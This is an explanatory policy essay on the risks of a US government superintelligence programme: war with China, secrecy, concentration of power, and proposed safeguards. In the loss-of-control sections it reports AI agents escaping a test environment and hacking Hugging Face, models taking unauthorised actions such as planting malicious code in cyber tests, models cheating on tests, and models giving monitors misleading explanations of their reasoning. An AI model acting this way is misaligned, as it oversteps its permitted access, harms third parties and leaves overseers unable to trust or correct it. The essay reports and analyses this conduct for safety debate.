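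Katzke and Futerman think a rival might persuade itself that *w* was low because it could limit its attack to cyber operations or conventional weapons. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a game don't risk their own cities, so the result is better evidence of the incentives leaders would face than of how often they would act on them.

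Fortifying the project could lower *s* in the long run, since a rival gains nothing from an attack that cannot work. But level 5 centres would take years to finish, and a rival that expected its attacks to fail once the centres opened would have a reason to act sooner. A government that wanted both security and peace would do better to start on security long before it started on superintelligence. Nevo recommends something similar when he asks for tools that labs could adopt quickly if needed.

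War could also start without anyone deciding to destroy a data centre. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces, so both sides would expect to win. Even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quicker to use their weapons in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a dispute over Taiwan turns into fighting. At present, war seems more likely to start that way than with a Chinese attack on Texas.

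Advocates of a programme reasonably reply that China would face certain danger if it attacked a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, but only uncertain danger if it waited, so the existing nuclear balance should protect the programme until it succeeds. The argument is consistent, but it relies on Chinese leaders trusting the United States to show restraint afterwards, when that balance might no longer protect them. Aschenbrenner's offer to share civilian benefits might help a little, but promises to dominate would not.

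Washington would face the same temptation if China started its own programme. The Harris brothers say an American project should coordinate from the start with intelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. If Beijing discovered such an operation against a Chinese lab, the two governments could face a serious crisis while superintelligence was still years away.

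## Safety and political control inside a secret, hurried programme

Even if no rival stole or stopped an American programme, the government would still have to keep control of the AI it built, and the country would have to keep control of the government. Advocates expect a single project to be safer than competing companies because it could use part of its lead to work on safety. Critics doubt that it would ever do so, and add that secrecy would shut out independent reviewers and that a war would increase pressure to use the AI early.

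### One project or several

Advocates of a merged project have a good example in the dispute over military use of Claude. Hours after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) concludes that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. A merged project would have no domestic competitor to take over the work.

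Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares one merged project with several competing ones in its research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It expects a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, since companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

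There was some evidence of this in August 2026. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities, while Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So a company under intense commercial pressure slowed down when its main rival did not. But OpenAI had released a newer version of Astra by November, so this is weak evidence that any company would accept a year's delay.

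The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If pooling chips made the United States faster, its lead would grow and it could pause later, when the AI became dangerous. Forethought lists several reasons this might fail. China might merge its own companies, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan. A large government project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Berg and Ho's estimates imply that pooling would put a state project about a year ahead of where the leading lab would otherwise be. If reorganising the labs took six months and China gained four by responding, only two months would remain for safety work.

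A government might not spend even those two months. Forethought points out that if politicians had justified a project as a way to beat China, it would be politically hard to stop at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead. The Manhattan Project offers some support for this, since it continued after its staff learned how far behind Germany was.

Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it is very uncertain about this. It also puts the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent should care more about ending the race among companies and could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

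### Why a decisive AI would be harder to control

Loss of control means people can no longer constrain what an AI does, even when it acts in ways they never intended. Developers have to specify the right goals, and even then training may give the AI different ones. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and freedom from interference, so a capable AI with slightly wrong goals might seek all of these.

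Katzke and Futerman argue that the advocates' own premise, that superintelligence could defeat any army, makes loss of control more likely, though they do not estimate how likely. For its first owner to keep an advantage over every rival, the AI would have to improve extremely quickly, leaving researchers little time to find out whether methods that controlled one generation still worked on a much stronger one. If the premise is right, losing control would also be as bad as losing a war to an unbeatable enemy.

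The AI might do safety research just as quickly, and labs are likely to try this. But the researchers would be relying on work by the systems they were trying to check, and they would still need time to examine it.

### The state of control in late 2026

Nobody yet has a reliable method for making AIs behave well. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic said in September that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

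The escape of OpenAI's agents in July illustrates the worry. According to Gibbons, the company was testing tens of thousands of agents in a closed environment and gave them a task that its designers believed was impossible. Without being told to by any person, the agents built an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided into teams. They then found a flaw that let them reach the internet and, also without being told to, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the information they needed.

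Other tests produced smaller incidents of the same kind. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and they included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into a public software project.

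On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerously widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main technical worries. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to cheat on them. The second is that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and the most advanced sometimes give misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them.

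Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to reporters, so the article does not show how common these views are. Neither company disputed the technical worries in its reply, though, and the summer's incidents fit them.

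Anthropic also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Axios reports that the company's unreleased "Model 2" already does coding, data generation and other work there. A government project that released nothing to the public would use its best models in much the same way, so an AI that misbehaved would already be inside the country's most sensitive laboratory.

### What secrecy and war would add

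The information in the previous few paragraphs is public because companies published reports, outside institutes ran tests and employees talked to journalists. After the Axios article, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. In a classified programme, an employee who gave a reporter the same information could go to prison. Congress might still hear of the problem, but only through a few members with clearances. Outside researchers could not check the work.

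Secrecy has safety benefits. It keeps dangerous models away from terrorists, and a government laboratory could test the models against classified information about weapons. A programme could also give clearances to independent experts, but the officials with the most to lose from a bad report would probably have a say in appointing them.

Kempkey and colleagues consider how armed conflict might raise the risk of losing control. Their study is about smaller wars, and they call this part of it their most speculative. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* sets out three routes:

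- Governments under attack may deploy AI before they have made it safe, because delay costs lives and territory.
- They may give the AI more access and authority, for instance by letting it issue orders without human approval when they are short of staff.
- They may find failures harder to notice and correct. Monitors may lack information from a war zone, mistake an AI's actions for an enemy's, or be unable to reach the machines to shut them down.

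Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge an objection to each route. Commanders may avoid unpredictable AI because a failure in battle can be disastrous. AI might help officials supervise more instead of replacing them, and satellites could make war zones easier to watch. Safety measures may reduce speed or ability only slightly, in which case war would create no reason to skip them. The researchers are also unsure whether war would add much to the pressure from ordinary competition.

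The second route looks weaker for the United States, because a great power at war would have more staff and stronger institutions than a fragile state. The first looks stronger, because a government that expected superintelligence to decide the war would have an enormous incentive to use it early. Early deployment can also be hard to reverse. For example, the military kept using Claude against Iran after the president's order.

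### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project had to assess a small risk of destroying the world while working in secret during a war. In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran Los Alamos, gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to study how a bomb would behave. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction across the whole atmosphere. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in a similar way.

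Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, who was then in charge of the work. Compton later wrote that they had agreed never to build the bomb unless calculations firmly ruled out such a fire. Katzke and Futerman quote his remark about this danger, that slavery under the Nazis would be better than ending humanity.

Hans Bethe, another of the Berkeley theorists, checked Teller's calculation and soon found that it rested on unjustified assumptions. The air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the fire would go out. The work continued, and Teller and others at Los Alamos went over the problem again. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote the best-known report on it in 1946, a year after the United States used the bomb. They concluded that no self-sustaining reaction was likely at any temperature, but thought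 further work highly desirable.

The people who checked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere were the same people building it. Robert Serber, who was at the Berkeley meeting, recalled that Compton mentioned the problem in a document that went to Washington, and that officials kept sending the question back. No independent group reviewed the answer, and the public knew nothing of it. In practice, Oppenheimer and Compton made the decision on Bethe's advice. On the night before the first test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

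Accounts differ on how much risk the scientists would accept. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the odds of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later said there had never been any such chance, because the reaction was impossible.

Mint's opinion column *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* defends Oppenheimer's decision partly by arguing that the government was trying to end the war without invading Japan. But the main check on whether the bomb could end the world took place in 1942, when the Americans were worried about a German bomb. Compton thought a German victory preferable to the risk, and the question was settled by physical calculation. The column makes a better point when it notes that only a few of the bomb's scientists feared it would end the world, whereas many leaders of AI companies say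 their own products could cause a catastrophe.

The physicists could also compare the energy that fusion would add with the energy that the air would lose, but AI researchers have no equation for predicting whether a model stronger than any before it will obey. Closed review sometimes failed even in physics. Before the 1954 Castle Bravo test, Los Alamos designers assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the hydrogen bomb's force. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force and spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands.

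### Who would command it

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that only the government can provide a sane chain of command for superintelligence. He thinks the alternative is a company whose chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the government. Presidents answer to voters, Congress and the courts, and American institutions have restrained powerful people for more than two centuries.

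Gibbons's warning about single decision-makers partly supports him, since she worries mainly about company heads, who are unelected and answer to investors. She notes that a president who misuses power can be impeached or removed under the 25th Amendment, and that officers can refuse an unlawful order to launch nuclear weapons, though she acknowledges questions about how well these safeguards work. But she proposes rules that bind every AI developer, which do not require the government to own the technology.

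The safeguards that Gibbons lists all depend on other people being able to resist. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would remove this ability. If an AI gave the United States a decisive advantage over China's army, it would give the few people who controlled it a similar advantage over everyone else in the United States. A president would have to persuade thousands of soldiers to carry out a coup, but would not have to persuade an obedient AI. They conclude that an American victory in the race could end liberal democracy, which the race was meant to protect.

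They suggest that the AI would need constitutional principles that outrank its operators' instructions, much as soldiers must refuse illegal orders. That aim is sensible but hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's requests for models that rarely refuse and with the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic. An AI that can refuse a president's orders also needs very good judgement about when to do so, because a mistaken refusal would be a small loss of control.

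Forethought identifies further ways one project would concentrate power. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker tools. It would also be closer to the White House, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. And fewer outside experts would be able to discover a secret loyalty, where someone has trained the AI to serve one person while appearing to serve the public.

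Keeping several competing AI companies would not remove these dangers. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) point out that they could still produce enormous inequality, and that someone trying to seize power could still use extortion. Barnett and Scher consider the overall effect on the balance of power unclear.

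In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the state to take control of frontier AI whatever critics prefer, because governments have always taken over technologies that threaten their monopoly on force. He cites Washington's repeated limits on access to the strongest models and its moves to shift AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. But he admits that officials often partly reverse such steps, so full control is less certain than he suggests. He thinks the useful question is how to meet real security needs while spreading some of the power.

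### How the project would end

A superintelligence programme would have no obvious end point. Barnett and Scher ask what the decisive advantage would consist of. They think it might be much safer to aim for one particular ability, such as a strong defensive technology, than to build superintelligence and then look for a use for it. A narrower goal might need a less capable AI, which would be easier to control.

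They also ask what the United States would do with its advantage. It would presumably have to stop other states from building superintelligence, which might require surveillance inside their borders. Could it persuade them by demonstrating its capabilities and promising to share the benefits, or would it have to use force? What would prevent the arrangement from becoming a permanent dictatorship once nobody could resist? Aschenbrenner's offer of civilian benefits addresses only a small part of these questions.

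Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that after a fast and concentrated intelligence explosion, the first project would decide what happened next. The project might return power to other people by publishing its models or giving them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

The bomb offers one fairly encouraging precedent, because in 1946 Congress moved the atomic programme from the Army to a civilian commission. However, the same law stopped the United States from sharing most atomic secrets with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb and thought the wartime agreements entitled it to continued access. A later Congress could do the same to allies who joined an AI coalition on Aschenbrenner's terms. An international project would give them a formal role. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours one, with reservations about bureaucracy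 and concentrated power.

Barnett and Scher rate the risks of four paths:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse by terrorists and others | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Agreed international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

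On these ratings, a national project is better than the present arrangement only at preventing misuse. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers, Barnett and Scher, whose institute thinks building superintelligence soon would likely lead to human extinction. People who expect control to be easy would rate the first two rows quite differently. The halt scores well partly because Barnett and Scher assume governments could agree on one, though they concede this would be difficult.

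They recommend that a national project decide early what evidence would make it stop. Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on their condition for stopping before they knew the answer. For an AI project, one reason to stop might be that developers could not prevent users from tricking models into breaking simple rules, since more complicated safety training would then probably fail too. The project would also need someone with the authority to act on the evidence, and its leaders might have to give up their own power.

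### Safeguards that people have proposed

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes what a careful government project might look like, without arguing for or against one. She based her proposals partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Technical staff would have to report dangerous abilities to the leadership, and either group could order an emergency pause. At set points, the project could continue only after showing that it was safe to do so.

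These points could depend on effective compute, a measure that includes better methods as well as more chips. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's policy required new tests after every doubling, Anthropic's after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold one. Over a 10,000-fold increase, the three rules would require 13, six and five rounds of tests. In an intelligence explosion, even 13 rounds might come within a few months, so she also wants reports at regular intervals and whenever a model shows an ability on a pre-agreed list. The reporting threshold would be well below the stopping threshold, to leave time to react.

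For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with a decision could object through a formal channel, where a representative would speak for them to keep them anonymous. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks would not be assessing their own work. This would correct the main weakness in how the Manhattan Project handled the question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

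Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, the final say on training new models. Other staff would develop ways to verify an international agreement, and would prepare for crises such as theft of the model or an attempt by insiders to seize power. The project would also limit the authority of its AI researchers.

The board would be the most important of these safeguards and perhaps the easiest to defeat. A president who wanted to go faster could try to replace its members or invoke an emergency, and a lawsuit to stop this would take longer than an intelligence explosion. Forethought asked what, concretely, would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and said it had seen no convincing answer.

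It suggests limiting what the project can do. The government would only pre-train models and test their safety, and would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Outsiders would then have tools nearly as strong as the government's, and enough expertise to notice abuses. But Chinese companies could learn from those models by distillation, as they do now, so greater protection against abuses at home would mean a smaller lead over China.
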